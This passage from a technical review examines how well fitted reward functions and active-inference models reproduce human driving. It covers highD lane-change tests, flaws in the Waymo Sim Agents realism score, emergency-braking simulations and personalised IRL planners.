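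The logarithm exists only if $\theta$ is negative, meaning the driver dislikes departing from the desired speed. The best fit is $\theta=-1/\big(2(v-v_d)^2\big)$, which is −0.5 for a driver 1 m/s below their desired speed and −0.02 for one 5 m/s below it. The further drivers are from their desired speed, the closer the best $\theta$ is to zero, and the more easily a computer search steps into positive values, where the logarithm is undefined.

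The evidence fits this explanation. In 97% of the failed cases, the initial gradient pushed the speed weight upwards and was at least ten times larger for that weight than for any other. None of 100 successful cases showed this pattern. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that forcing the weight to stay negative might have prevented the failures, but they did not test this. The failures probably also distorted the sample, because someone who pulls out to speed up spends much of the recording far below their top speed.

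They then put each of the 3,279 successfully fitted agents back into the scene used to fit its weights. The agent always took the action with the highest reward and was given the future movements of all surrounding vehicles.

| | Agents | Share of agents | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |
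| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |

If the failed fits are included, the method reproduced 24% of the 5,581 lane changes.

The agents that changed lane did so closer to the vehicle ahead than the people had. When they crossed the lane marking, their inverse time to collision averaged 0.47 per second, against 0.19 for the people, which corresponds to about two seconds before impact instead of five. Their time gap averaged 0.85 seconds, against 1.05, or 25 metres instead of 31 at the average speed in these scenes, 29.7 m/s. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but they are small compared with the variation between drivers, at about 0.3 standard deviations for the inverse time to collision and 0.23 for the time gap. The agents and the people approached in a similar way, with the gap shrinking and the urgency rising until they pulled out.

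The agents were less humanlike when following another car. Human drivers drift back and forth around a gap they find comfortable. Most of the agents that stayed behind closed in as if to overtake but never pulled out, and ended up tailgating.

### Why the agents hit the car ahead

No driver in the recordings crashed, so the crashes must come from the model. Siebinga and colleagues replayed a random selection of runs and traced many of the collisions to how the fixed collision feature affects the fitted weight.

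Imagine a driver in the right-hand lane, 45 metres behind a slow car. In the left lane, 15 metres ahead, a faster car is pulling away. The driver moves left behind the faster car, which is safe because the gap is growing. With $\sigma_x=15$ metres, the collision feature has these values:

| | Slow car ahead | Faster car in the left lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in the right lane | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
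| Driver in the left lane | 0.000 | 0.607 | 0.61 |

The feature contains distance but not speed, so by this measure the lane change takes the driver from almost no danger into considerable danger. A large collision weight would make the recorded lane change improbable, so fitting moves the weight close to zero, as if the driver hardly minded collisions.

With these weights, the collision weight is small but still negative, so moving left lowers the reward more than staying does, and the agent stays in the right-hand lane as it approaches the slow car. Suppose the agent's target speed is 120 km/h and the slow car is doing 85 km/h, a difference of 9.7 m/s. With an invented speed weight of −0.2, following at the slower speed lowers the reward by about 19 at every instant. If the fit has shrunk the collision weight to −10, driving into the other car lowers it by at most 10, so the agent keeps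 its speed and hits the car.

The bell shape of the feature makes this worse. Over 0.2 seconds, an agent can respond to little more than the slope of the penalty at its current position. With $\sigma_x=15$ metres, the slope is steepest 15 metres from the centre of the other car and falls to about half its maximum by the time the bumpers touch, at about 5 metres between the centres. The agent's incentive to brake therefore weakens during the last metres.

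Siebinga and colleagues point out that fitting made a flawed reward more harmful. With the same features and sensible weights set by hand, they would expect the flaw to cause badly timed lane changes. When the weights were fitted to real lane changes, it caused crashes.

In other cases no weights would have helped. One person in the recordings joined a slow, crowded left lane to get past a lorry further ahead. At first the lane change brings only disadvantages, and the benefit comes long after the 0.2 seconds the agent considers.

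They recommend replacing the distance with a measure from research on human drivers, such as time to collision. In the example, the driver will never hit the faster car in the left lane if both keep their speed, so moving behind it would carry no penalty. The slow car ahead is less than five seconds away, so staying in the right-hand lane would be penalized instead.

### How much the test shows

The largest doubt about the highD test concerns its 0.2-second horizon. Siebinga and colleagues took the five steps from the earlier study and the step length from the video's frame rate. They also limited sideways acceleration to 1.63 m/s², the highest value in the dataset, so an agent starting straight ahead can move only about 3 centimetres sideways within its horizon. It compares paths a few centimetres apart, never a lane change with staying in lane. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent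 Foresight for Human Decision-Making* lets its drivers plan 12 to 24 steps ahead, each lasting 0.2 seconds. A longer horizon might also reduce the problem with the collision feature, because the penalty for being near a faster car would fade as that car pulled away. The test cannot separate the effect of the feature from that of the horizon.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted each agent to a single lane change. They argue that more recordings of the same driver would help only slightly, because the problem is the reward's features. This is convincing for their reward, since a second recording in which the driver brakes behind a lorry would raise the collision weight and make the safe lane change hard to explain again.

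The fit also put no limits on the signs of the weights, so it could reward closeness to the road edge, which could account for some of the 493 agents that left the road. The fit treated speed as something the driver sets directly, but when driving, the agents chose accelerations of up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity and far more than an ordinary car can manage.

Siebinga and colleagues counted every overlap with another vehicle as a collision, so some of the 875 collisions may not have been the agents' fault. Vehicles that replay a recording cannot brake for an agent in front of them. For this reason, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count at-fault collisions separately. When they placed a network trained on 52 days of driving among replayed traffic, it collided in 4.4% of runs but was at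 fault in only 1.6% of runs.

The 593 agents that stayed behind did not match their own drivers, but other people might have stayed behind too. In a later study of similar scenes from highD, described in his thesis *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, Siebinga (2024) found that people approaching a slower vehicle differ both in whether they change lane and in how hard they brake if they don't.

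Other parts of the design favoured the model. Each agent faced the same scene it had learned from, with perfect knowledge of the traffic, and still failed in most cases. But these results cover only one reward function, and Siebinga and colleagues say that a model with different features needs its own validation. Huang and colleagues' reward measures risk by time gap, looks five seconds ahead and fixes the collision weight at −10, so the same sequence of errors could not occur. Better features alone don't guarantee safe driving, though, since the models of Khakpour and colleagues and of *HAD-Gen* also crashed far more often than people do.

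### Scoring whole traffic scenes

The highD test put one simulated car among replayed vehicles, but in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, a model controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the model receives a map and one second of real traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Only one real continuation exists, so the score is an estimate of how probable it is, based on the 32 simulated ones.

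For each road user, the computer collects all the simulated values of a feature, such as speed, and sorts them into bins. If 10% of the simulated speeds fall in the bin that contains the real speed at some moment, that moment counts as 0.1. In the notation of Ahmadi and colleagues, the score is

$$\text{realism}=\sum_d w_d\Big[\prod_{a,t}\hat P_{d,a}\big(k^*_{d,a,t}\big)\Big]^{1/|V|}$$

where $d$ is the feature and $w_d$ its weight in the score, $a$ is the road user, $t$ the moment, and $k^*$ the bin with the real value. $|V|$ is the number of values multiplied together, so the bracket is a geometric mean. The features cover motion, distance and time to collision, crashes, and position on the road. The 2025 version added red-light violations.

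The scores of some well-known approaches show the range:

| Model | Realism score | Version of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Every road user keeps its velocity | 0.399 | 2025 |
| SUMO, rule-based | 0.653 | 2024 |
| SMART-R1, neural network | 0.7855 | 2025 |
| RLFTSim, neural network | 0.7867 | 2025 |

The first and third figures come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), and SUMO's from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Ahmadi and colleagues' own model, RLFTSim, had the highest score in their May 2026 comparison, 0.0006 ahead of the next entry. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is holding no formal challenge in 2026 but has kept the leaderboard open. Most of the leading models predict each road user's next short movement from the previous ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. RLFTSim starts from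 such a network, then trains it further using the realism score itself as the reward. Ahmadi and colleagues concede that scores may be levelling off partly because the measure is inadequate, not because the simulations are nearly perfect.

Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, tested the measure with artificial drivers. On recordings without crashes or off-road driving, 32 exact copies of the real trajectory scored 0.820 and random driving scored 0.454. Adding one false collision to each of the 32 copies cut the score to 0.57, while adding one at every instant of a single copy barely changed it, because the score counts only whether a run contains a collision. The order of events doesn't affect the score either, so a car that accelerates hard at the start can score the same as one that does so at the end.

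Her most striking test used 5,000 randomly chosen recordings, including the faulty ones. About 4.2% of the trajectories in Waymo's data contain a collision and 16.3% leave the road, nearly all of them presumably because of labelling errors. A driver that copied the real trajectories but never crashed or left the road scored 0.72, which would put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. A driver that also copied the errors scored higher. *SPACeR* (2025) reports a similar distortion without any error in the data. The recorded car turned into a car park, while the simulated one continued safely along the road and got a low score for keeping to the map.

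Cornelisse notes that Waymo designed the realism score to compare distributions of behaviour, not to judge whether a car is fit for the road. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the most realistic network scored 0.755 and caused collisions in 1.6% of runs, while a policy that scored 0.725 caused them in 0.7%. Some researchers now publish crash rates alongside the score. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) counts collisions, off-road driving and traffic violations for all moving road users, because the official score covers only selected ones.

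A high realism score also doesn't show whether a model drives like a particular person. The score describes traffic in general, and each Waymo recording lasts only nine seconds. To find out whether a reward captures how one owner drives, an engineer still has to compare the model with that owner.

### Human judges

People can spot strange driving that a statistical comparison misses. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* compares simulated drivers with the highD recordings by their distributions of speed, acceleration, distance to the vehicle ahead and relative speed. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. None of the simulated drivers uses a fitted reward.

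| Simulated driver | Average divergence from highD | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained by behaviour cloning | 0.03 | 63% |
| Random accelerations | 0.05 | 91% |
| Attention-based network | 0.15 | 45% |
| IDM with MOBIL | 0.31 | 0.06% |

By this measure, a car that accelerates and steers at random is far more human than IDM. Random driving probably covers the whole range of speeds and gaps in the recordings, while the rule-based cars all behave alike. The researchers thought IDM drove more like people, but they were judging their own experiment by watching the simulations and did not describe a blind comparison.

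Human judgement is slow to collect. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which ranking one traffic simulation could take more than 40 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 rankings would take over 110 hours. Waymo nevertheless uses human raters in its benchmark for driving systems that plan directly from camera images. According to *SimWAM* (2026), the benchmark combines a Rater Feedback Score with displacement error and concentrates on unusual situations, where matching the recorded path is a poor standard.

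Raters can tell whether driving is sensible or human, but they can't tell whether it resembles a particular person's driving unless they know how that person drives. Sun and colleagues came closer to testing this resemblance by showing their ten student raters a real roundabout drive beside the simulated ones.

### Later tests

Song's cut-in study also tested learned rewards on highD, but only for the choice of manoeuvre. The most precise model was right in 76.4% of scenes, compared with 59.8% for the rival physics-based model. Always predicting "stay" would have been right about as often as the better model.

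Cornelisse and colleagues came close to human driving with a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. A neural network learned from this reward in a simulation where copies of it drove all the vehicles. With the reward alone, the network drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, because an early arrival counted for more than a late one. On average, it was 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded car along the route.

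The researchers then added a penalty for deviating from a second network trained to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. The error along the route fell to 5.6 metres, and at-fault collisions among replayed traffic fell from 2.1% to 0.7% of runs. The average run lasted 64 steps instead of 38. Collisions were also milder, with 2% changing the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% before.

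One car owner could easily record half an hour of driving, but Cornelisse and colleagues took their half hour from many short scenes rather than from one person. They used the trajectories of Waymo's own self-driving car, the most accurately measured vehicle in each scene, so the data may partly reflect Waymo's software.

The model that most closely matches human driving at both the tactical and the operational level does not maximise a reward. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), pairs of people drove two simulated cars towards a merging point, using only acceleration and braking. They held one acceleration for a while, then switched to another, rather than adjusting it continuously.

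Siebinga built this habit into a model in which each driver keeps to a plan until the perceived risk passes a personal limit. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) compares it with the experiment. The model reproduced who went first, the gaps between the cars, and for most pairs the strength of each driver's braking and acceleration. It also reproduced misunderstandings in which both drivers began with the same action. But its largest departures from the initial speed were 0.31 m/s greater than people's, and differences in speed between the two cars affected its inputs in the opposite direction to people's.

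The experiment was much simpler than motorway driving. It had two cars, no steering and no right of way, and each participant merged 110 times with the same opponent. Siebinga lists extending the model to more vehicles and full control as one of the main open problems, so it has not yet been tested on the lane changes where the fitted rewards failed.

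## What changes when the model driver sees, predicts and plans imperfectly?

The agents in the highD test crashed where people had driven safely, but in an emergency a reward model can make the opposite mistake and avoid crashes that people would have. A simulated driver who knows where every vehicle will go, and compares all plans afresh at each instant, brakes as soon as the car ahead does. People take a second or more because they need time to notice the braking and give up the plan they had. At an intersection, they may lose more time because they expect the other driver to yield.

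A car that models nearby drivers as perfect reward maximisers will expect them to react sooner than they can. This assumption also distorts inferred rewards, as misjudged gaps do, because a driver who brakes late after noticing a hazard late seems not to mind risk. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) similarly argues that the reward functions of models with full information may misrepresent how real road users decide.

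### Distorted odds and a limit on risk

Some earlier models gave up perfect rationality but kept a formula for what the driver wants. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, changed how the driver weighs uncertain outcomes. Someone waiting to enter a roundabout can go or wait. Going pays off if the approaching car yields, and otherwise ends in hard braking. A rational driver would multiply the score of each outcome by its probability $p$. In cumulative prospect theory, the driver uses a distorted probability instead:

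$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 means no distortion. Sun and colleagues fitted a linear reward with the local approximation, then fitted $\gamma$ to the recorded decisions and got 0.67. With this value, the modelled driver treats a 5% chance as about 12% and a 90% chance as about 76%.

Sun and colleagues had recordings of 67 pairs of cars at one roundabout entry. Their model predicted 95.45% of the decisions correctly, compared with 81.82% for a rule based on which car will arrive first. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, so the difference may be only three cases. A neural network reached 97% when pieces of the same encounter appeared in both the training and the test data, but only 65% on encounters it had not seen. It is unclear whether distorting the probabilities improved the predictions, because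 Sun and colleagues did not test the same reward with undistorted probabilities. Loss aversion played no part, since they set the reference point so that every outcome counted as a gain.

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, changed the driver's goal. Their driver pursues a desired speed as long as the perceived risk stays below a personal limit, and makes no effort to reduce the risk further. Perceived risk is a sum over all points of the road scene:

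$$C=\sum_{x,y}\text{cost}(x,y)\times\text{field}(x,y)$$

The cost is high where there is something dangerous to hit. The field represents the driver's belief about where the car might be in the next few seconds. It is highest at the car and falls to zero at the distance the car covers within a fixed look-ahead time. It widens as the driver turns the wheel, because steering errors grow with the steering angle. At a higher speed the field reaches further and overlaps with more hazards, so the driver slows down. On an empty road, the modelled driver doesn't correct a small offset from the lane centre, whereas a reward maximiser with a lane-centre feature would always steer back.

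Kolekar and colleagues simulated seven situations, including bends, narrow lanes, parked cars and overtaking, and compared the results with published studies. Like people, the model cut corners more on tight bends, and it drove faster and wandered more in wide lanes. They compared only trends, not exact values, because no published study matched the simulated conditions. The parameters came from one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulator ten times normally and ten times fast.

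Siebinga's merging model, described in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, also uses a limit on perceived risk. In a simulation of two merging drivers, changing one driver's limit makes that driver more aggressive or more cautious. All this work concerns ordinary driving, where a half-second delay seldom determines the outcome.

### From noticing to braking

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) simulates a driver in emergencies. It adds several human limitations to the model of routine driving in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues). The simulated driver always has a plan for the next six seconds, made up of accelerations and steering movements in steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step the driver looks at the road, predicts what the other vehicle will do, and either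 continues with the plan or makes a new one.

**Seeing.** The driver doesn't observe distances and speeds directly. They observe the angle that the other vehicle takes up in their field of view, and the rate at which this angle grows, which psychologists call looming. For a vehicle of width $d$ at distance $\Delta x$, with closing speed $\Delta v$, the looming is approximately

$$\dot\varphi\approx\frac{d\,\Delta v}{\Delta x^2+d^2/4}$$

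The driver can't perceive looming below 0.00215 radians per second. In the motorway scene at the start, the car is 120 metres behind the lorry and closing at 9.7 m/s. If the lorry is 2.5 metres wide, its looming is about 0.0017 radians per second, so the driver can't yet see that the gap is shrinking. The looming passes the threshold at about 106 metres, 1.4 seconds later. Distances are also harder to judge from afar, since the same error in the angle causes roughly four times the error in distance when the vehicle is twice as far away.

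**Predicting.** The driver imagines 75 futures for the other vehicle, with random changes in its acceleration and steering. If all physically possible futures counted equally, many would have an ordinary oncoming car drift across the centre line, and the driver would brake or swerve for harmless traffic. Schumann and colleagues therefore give more weight to futures in which the other vehicle keeps to the rules. The weight of each imagined state is

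$$\min\left\{p_{\text{now}},\;\frac{2\,p_{\text{next}}\,p_{\text{later}}}{p_{\text{next}}+p_{\text{later}}}\right\}$$

where the three values of $p$ measure rule-following in that state, one step later and four seconds later.

*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* describes an earlier version of the model, in which an oncoming car scored 1 in its own lane and 0.02 in the wrong one. While the car is in its own lane, a future in which it crosses the line within four seconds has a weight of 2 × 0.02 / 1.02, or about 0.04, so the driver treats crossing as 25 times less likely than staying in lane. Once the car is across the line, $p_{\text{now}}$ is 0.02 and a future in which it stays there has a weight of 1, the maximum, so the driver stops favouring futures in which the car turns back.

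**Giving up the old plan.** Psychologists explain many quick decisions by evidence accumulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes the usual form for driving, in which noisy evidence builds up towards one of two boundaries, such as accepting a gap or waiting. Schumann and colleagues use a single boundary and no noise, and the evidence is how badly the current plan is expected to turn out:

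$$E_t=E_{t-1}+\lambda\,\epsilon_t$$

The surprise $\epsilon_t$ is the difference between the best possible score for the next six seconds and the expected score of the current plan. The constant $\lambda$ is about 0.0000011. The driver makes a completely new plan when $E$ reaches 1. Until then, the driver only adds one more step to the end of the current plan.

A plan that leads to a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s loses 10,000 points for each step from the impact to the end of the plan. If the impact is four seconds away, ten steps remain, and the surprise is about 100,000. $E$ then rises by 0.11 per step and reaches 1 after nine steps, or 1.8 seconds. If the impact is two seconds away, 20 steps remain, and $E$ reaches 1 after one second. The real calculation is more complicated because the impact gets closer in the meantime, but this is why people in the model react faster to more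 urgent threats. Uncertainty slows their reactions, because the surprise is only half as large if half of the imagined futures end in a collision.

To find a new plan, the model driver draws 100 random plans, keeps the best ten, draws 100 more that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds. This usually finds a good plan but not the best one. Schumann and colleagues deliberately limit the search to represent how little planning a person can do under time pressure.

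Drivers use one foot for both pedals, so the model driver spends 0.2 seconds on neither pedal when switching from accelerating to braking. The model also limits how fast the driver can press or release a pedal.

In one simulated emergency, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes hard. The driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, and the surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold. Moving the foot takes 0.2 seconds more, so the car begins to slow down 1.4 seconds after the one ahead.

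### Preferences that work as a reward

Active inference describes what an agent wants as a probability distribution over observations, in which preferred observations are more probable. The simulated driver has a separate distribution for each preference, and their product is the overall distribution $p(o)$. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Leaving out constants, a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes a squared term with weight $1/(2\sigma^2)$, so with the published values

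$$\ln p(o)=-2\,(v-v_0)^2-50\,a^2-1250\,\omega^2+\ln p_{\text{lane}}+\ln p_{\text{collision}}+\ln p_{\text{margin}}$$

This is a linear reward like the ones in the previous sections, with speed $v$, acceleration $a$ and steering rate $\omega$ among its features. The full list, in penalty points per 0.2-second step, is:

| Preference | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Keep the starting speed $v_0$ | 2 × (difference in m/s)² |
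| Accelerate and brake gently | 50 × (acceleration in m/s²)² |
| Steer gently | 1,250 × (steering rate in radians per second)² |
| Stay in lane | 1,000 on a lane marking or in an oncoming lane |
| Stay on the road | 15,000 off the road |
| Avoid collisions | 10,000 at a relative speed of 10 m/s, more at higher speeds |
| Keep a safety margin | Applies if the driver, reacting after one second, could not stop in time when the other vehicle brakes hard |

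The sizes of the penalties help explain why drivers in the simulations tended to brake behind a stopping car at low speed and steer around it at high speed. A driver who wanted to go at 10 m/s loses 200 points per step for standing still, and one who wanted to go at 25 m/s loses 1,250. The penalty for crossing a lane marking is 1,000 points.

A plan's full score also includes the value of the information it is expected to yield, so a driver might slow down to see round a corner. Without that part, the driver maximises expected reward under uncertainty. This is close to computational rationality, which assumes that people act nearly optimally given their wishes and their mental and physical limits.

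Only the ratios of the penalties are meaningful, as with the weights in a maximum-entropy model. Here $\lambda$ takes the place of the driver's consistency, so multiplying all the penalties by ten and dividing $\lambda$ by ten changes only the small contribution of information.

### Three emergencies

Schumann and colleagues set the parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They used one set of values for both and kept it for a third, a car that fails to yield at an intersection.

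For the braking car, the researchers combined different speeds and time gaps into 28 starting conditions and ran each one 32 times, for 896 runs in all. Response times closely matched a trend line from a published analysis of many braking experiments, and braking strength closely matched one from recordings of real emergencies in the United States and Africa. Simulated drivers responded later when the gap was longer, and braked harder when the inverse time to collision was higher at the moment they began to brake. At time gaps of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, the response time stayed at about one second, and some runs with the shortest gap ended in a collision. The human data don't cover gaps that short. There also aren't detailed enough data on when people brake and when they swerve, so the model's pattern of choices between the two is a prediction for future experiments.

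*Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) reports the human data for the oncoming car, collected in a driving simulator in Leeds. A car approaching in the opposite lane suddenly steered towards the participant's lane, always with the same time left before a collision. When the car crossed the lane at a steep angle, most people escaped behind it into the opposite lane. When it headed straight for the participant, most people crashed. When it entered the lane only partly, people typically escaped towards the edge of the road.

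The model reproduced all three outcomes in 64 runs per variant, compared with 21 or 22 people. In the medium variant, 82.3% of its runs ended in a collision. In one of these, the driver brakes hard at the first re-plan and steers slightly towards the edge of the road, because they still expect the other car to return to its lane. The driver re-plans three more times but finds no escape, since the other car might go either way and the remaining space is shrinking.

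The simulated and human drivers had similar median response times, about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car began to turn. That car needs several seconds to reach the driver's lane, which helps explain the long response times. People steered earliest in the shallow variant, but the model did not reproduce this difference, and its simulated drivers steered at least half a second later than people did in that variant. Schumann and colleagues suggest that many people in the steep variant braked first and steered late, which the model seldom does.

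The intersection test is stronger evidence because the parameters were already fixed. The human data come from *Driver Response to Right Turning Path Intrusions at Signalized Intersections* (Ziraldo, Attalla and colleagues, 2020). Participants in a Canadian simulator approached a green light, and a car from the right turned into their lane on red without yielding. In one variant, the car had been waiting at the stop line and set off when the participant was about four seconds away. In the other, the car never stopped and crossed the line when the participant was about 1.5 seconds from the intersection. Participants later began to expect the hazard, so Schumann and colleagues used only their first encounters, 26 for each variant.

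In 96 runs per variant, the simulated drivers avoided most collisions with the car that had been waiting but often hit the one that never stopped, as people did. They responded faster to the moving car, and their median response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. In the variant with the moving car, they crashed slightly less often than people did. About a tenth of the human drivers in that variant crashed without any visible reaction, perhaps because of distraction, which the model doesn't represent.

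Two details weaken this result slightly. Schumann and colleagues kept the parameters the same, but they had to specify which rule the simulated driver expects a turning car to follow, because the model includes only the rules relevant to each scene. A driver with the wrong rule would have reacted at a different time. The human samples are also small. If half of 26 drivers crash, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the comparison can detect only large differences in collision rates.

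### Removing one limitation at a time

To find out which parts of the model matter, Schumann and colleagues ran seven simplified versions through the same emergencies. The table summarises how each differed from the full model. The two versions that change how the driver perceives looming share a row.

| Removed | Braking car | Oncoming car | Car failing to yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Much faster responses | Much faster responses, but most shallow incursions end in a crash | Much faster responses, no crashes with the moving car |
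| Noise in predictions | Slightly slower responses | Faster responses, no crashes | Faster responses, no crashes |
| Foot change between pedals | Braking 0.2 s earlier | Braking 0.2 s earlier | Braking 0.2 s earlier |
| Looming, or only its threshold | Faster responses at long gaps | No major effect | No major effect |
| Expectation that others follow rules | Marginally slower responses | Fewer crashes in the medium variant, more in the shallow one | Faster responses, almost no crashes |
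| Value of information | Some effect on response times | No significant effect | No significant effect |

All these versions of the model have the same preferences. In the medium incursion, the full model crashed in more than four out of five runs, while the version without prediction noise never crashed. An analyst who assumed perfect prediction would attribute such crashes to a low weight on avoiding collisions, although the simulated driver's weight is very high.

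Faster reactions do not always help. Without evidence accumulation, the driver in the shallow variant brakes before it is clear which side to pass on. The car stops partly in the other car's path and can't move sideways once it is stationary.

The version without noise escapes the oncoming car by swerving early, which works because the other car never turns back. If the other car had returned to its own lane, the early swerve could have caused a crash. Johnson and colleagues say the same applies when judging human drivers, since a manoeuvre that looks obviously right afterwards may have been a gamble at the time.

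Expecting others to follow the rules delays the simulated driver's response to the car that fails to yield, but not to the other two hazards. The driver still needs this expectation in ordinary traffic. In the supplement to the earlier version, Schumann and colleagues simulated two cars passing each other at 15 m/s in their own lanes, 20 times with the expectation and 20 times without it. The simulated driver carried on as usual in all but one of the runs with the expectation, but without it drivers moved towards the edge of the road, braked, or did both, although nothing was wrong.

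The limit on planning also contributes to crashes. When the driver could evaluate ten times as many plans, collisions fell from 82.3% to 51.6% of runs in the medium incursion and from 6.3% to 3.1% in the shallow one. About half of the medium runs still ended in a crash, so a better search doesn't make up for not knowing what the other car will do. The human data constrain the number of plans only loosely, since the match changed little when Schumann and colleagues varied it in a separate analysis.

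Removing the value of information made little difference, because drivers in these emergencies have little chance to learn more and the other car doesn't react to them. The scale of the numbers may also contribute, since information enters the score as a logarithm while a predicted crash subtracts 10,000 points at every step. Schumann and colleagues accept that, without this part, their model resembles an existing engineering method that plans ahead under uncertainty. They keep it for situations such as a blocked view, where it changes the driver's behaviour. The tests therefore support the human limitations in the model much more than they support active inference as a theory. A model with the same limitations and an ordinary reward function would probably have reproduced the same crashes.

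The comparison slightly favours the full model, because Schumann and colleagues chose the parameters using that model. A simplified version with its own parameters might have come closer to the human data. Separate parameters are unlikely to make the version without evidence accumulation, which responds as soon as it detects a change, match human behaviour, but they could matter for the smaller differences.

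### One set of parameters for every driver

Schumann and colleagues chose the values in the table, such as the penalty of 10,000 for a collision, rather than inferring them from data as IRL infers weights. They took 12 parameters from earlier work and adjusted 13 by hand, usually after trying three or four values of each. Changing most of the parameters had little effect on the results, but moderate changes to $\lambda$ or the collision penalty made the model much worse. Together these two largely determine how quickly surprise builds up when a crash is coming. Schumann and colleagues recommend a systematic fitting method for future versions, since hand-tuning is impractical on a large scale.

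The other vehicle follows a fixed path and never responds to the driver, so it won't brake to make room or react to honking or flashing headlights. The tests involve only one such vehicle, but a later paper by the same group, *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction*, extends the approach to two drivers who respond to each other. The model calculates looming only for objects straight ahead, and it leaves out fog, darkness and peripheral vision. It also includes habits that differ between countries, such as what drivers expect at a red light.

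A neural network trained on recorded traffic would avoid much of this manual work and run faster. Schumann and colleagues tried one such network, ADAPT, on the oncoming car, and it did not capture what people did. They blame its simple training objective and the fact that its training data contained few emergencies. Four of the seven authors worked for Waymo, which has a commercial interest in driver models as benchmarks for its own cars, and two of them also took part in the Leeds experiment.

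The clearest mismatch with the human data is that simulated response times vary much less than human ones. This is because every run uses the same parameters and only the random predictions and plans differ, whereas some people notice sooner, tolerate more risk or prefer braking to steering. Adding noise to the accumulation of surprise would widen the spread, but it would do so by making each driver erratic, not by representing differences between drivers.

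*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) trains a single network that can simulate drivers with different limits, because it takes the parameters that describe a driver as inputs. The simulated driver knows its own car's motion almost exactly but sees the surrounding traffic imprecisely. The reward is an ordinary one that includes a penalty for looming.

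Finding the right parameters for a real person is harder. A car can record its owner's lane changes every day, but true emergencies are rare, and repeated simulator trials can't replace them. Participants in the Canadian study reacted differently once they had met the hazard, so each could supply only one measurement of their response to a surprise.

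## Can a car learn the style its user wants and stay safe?

Engineers can fit a reward function to recordings of an owner's everyday driving and give it to the car's planner. This approach assumes that people want a car to drive as they do, and it copies an owner's dangerous habits along with the harmless ones.

### From fitted weights to a driven path

In 2015, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard used an optimiser to fit rewards to recordings of real motorway driving. The same optimiser can plan a car's path once the reward weights are final. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022) reports that their method produced a different average acceleration and jerk for each of two users.

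More recent planners choose from a list of candidates. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, describe one for city traffic. The group includes all three researchers behind the Hollywood Freeway study, and the candidates are again smooth five-second curves. Ten target speeds, from a standstill to the speed limit, and up to three lanes give 10 to 30 of them. For each candidate, a neural network predicts three possible futures for up to ten surrounding road users. A linear cost then scores the candidate on seven features:

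- the difference between its speed and the speed limit
- its highest acceleration, jerk and sideways acceleration
- its closeness to the vehicle ahead and to vehicles alongside
- the collisions predicted along it

A conventional trajectory planner refines the best-scoring candidate. Choosing that candidate takes less than 0.4 seconds when the candidates are processed in parallel. Fitting the seven weights, which happens before the car drives, takes about 500 updates of 28 seconds each, or just under four hours.

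In the Hollywood Freeway study, accuracy fell when forecasts replaced the recorded futures. Here the weights come from the same kind of forecasts that the planner uses on the road, and the planner did about as well with them as with the true futures. The test used 2,246 recorded scenes:

| Planner | Final position error (m) | Correct speed decision | Correct lane decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with MOBIL | 7.59 | 75.2% | 75.6% |
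| Network that outputs speed and lane directly | 5.66 | 91.1% | 85.6% |
| Network that scores the candidates | 2.91 | 96.6% | 89.9% |
| Learned linear cost | 2.78 | 95.4% | 90.1% |

The position errors in the last two rows are for the best of three guesses, while the first two planners made one guess each. It is fairer to compare the last two rows with each other, where a sum of seven weighted features did as well as a neural network.

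Huang, Liu and colleagues also kept the forecasts fixed and changed only the source of the weights. An expert's hand-set weights produced clearly less humanlike choices than learned weights did. Maximum-entropy weights were only slightly better than maximum-margin weights, which make the recorded path outscore the alternatives by the widest possible margin. The test put the expert at a disadvantage because it measured similarity to the recordings, which the learning methods optimise, while an expert may be aiming for comfort instead.

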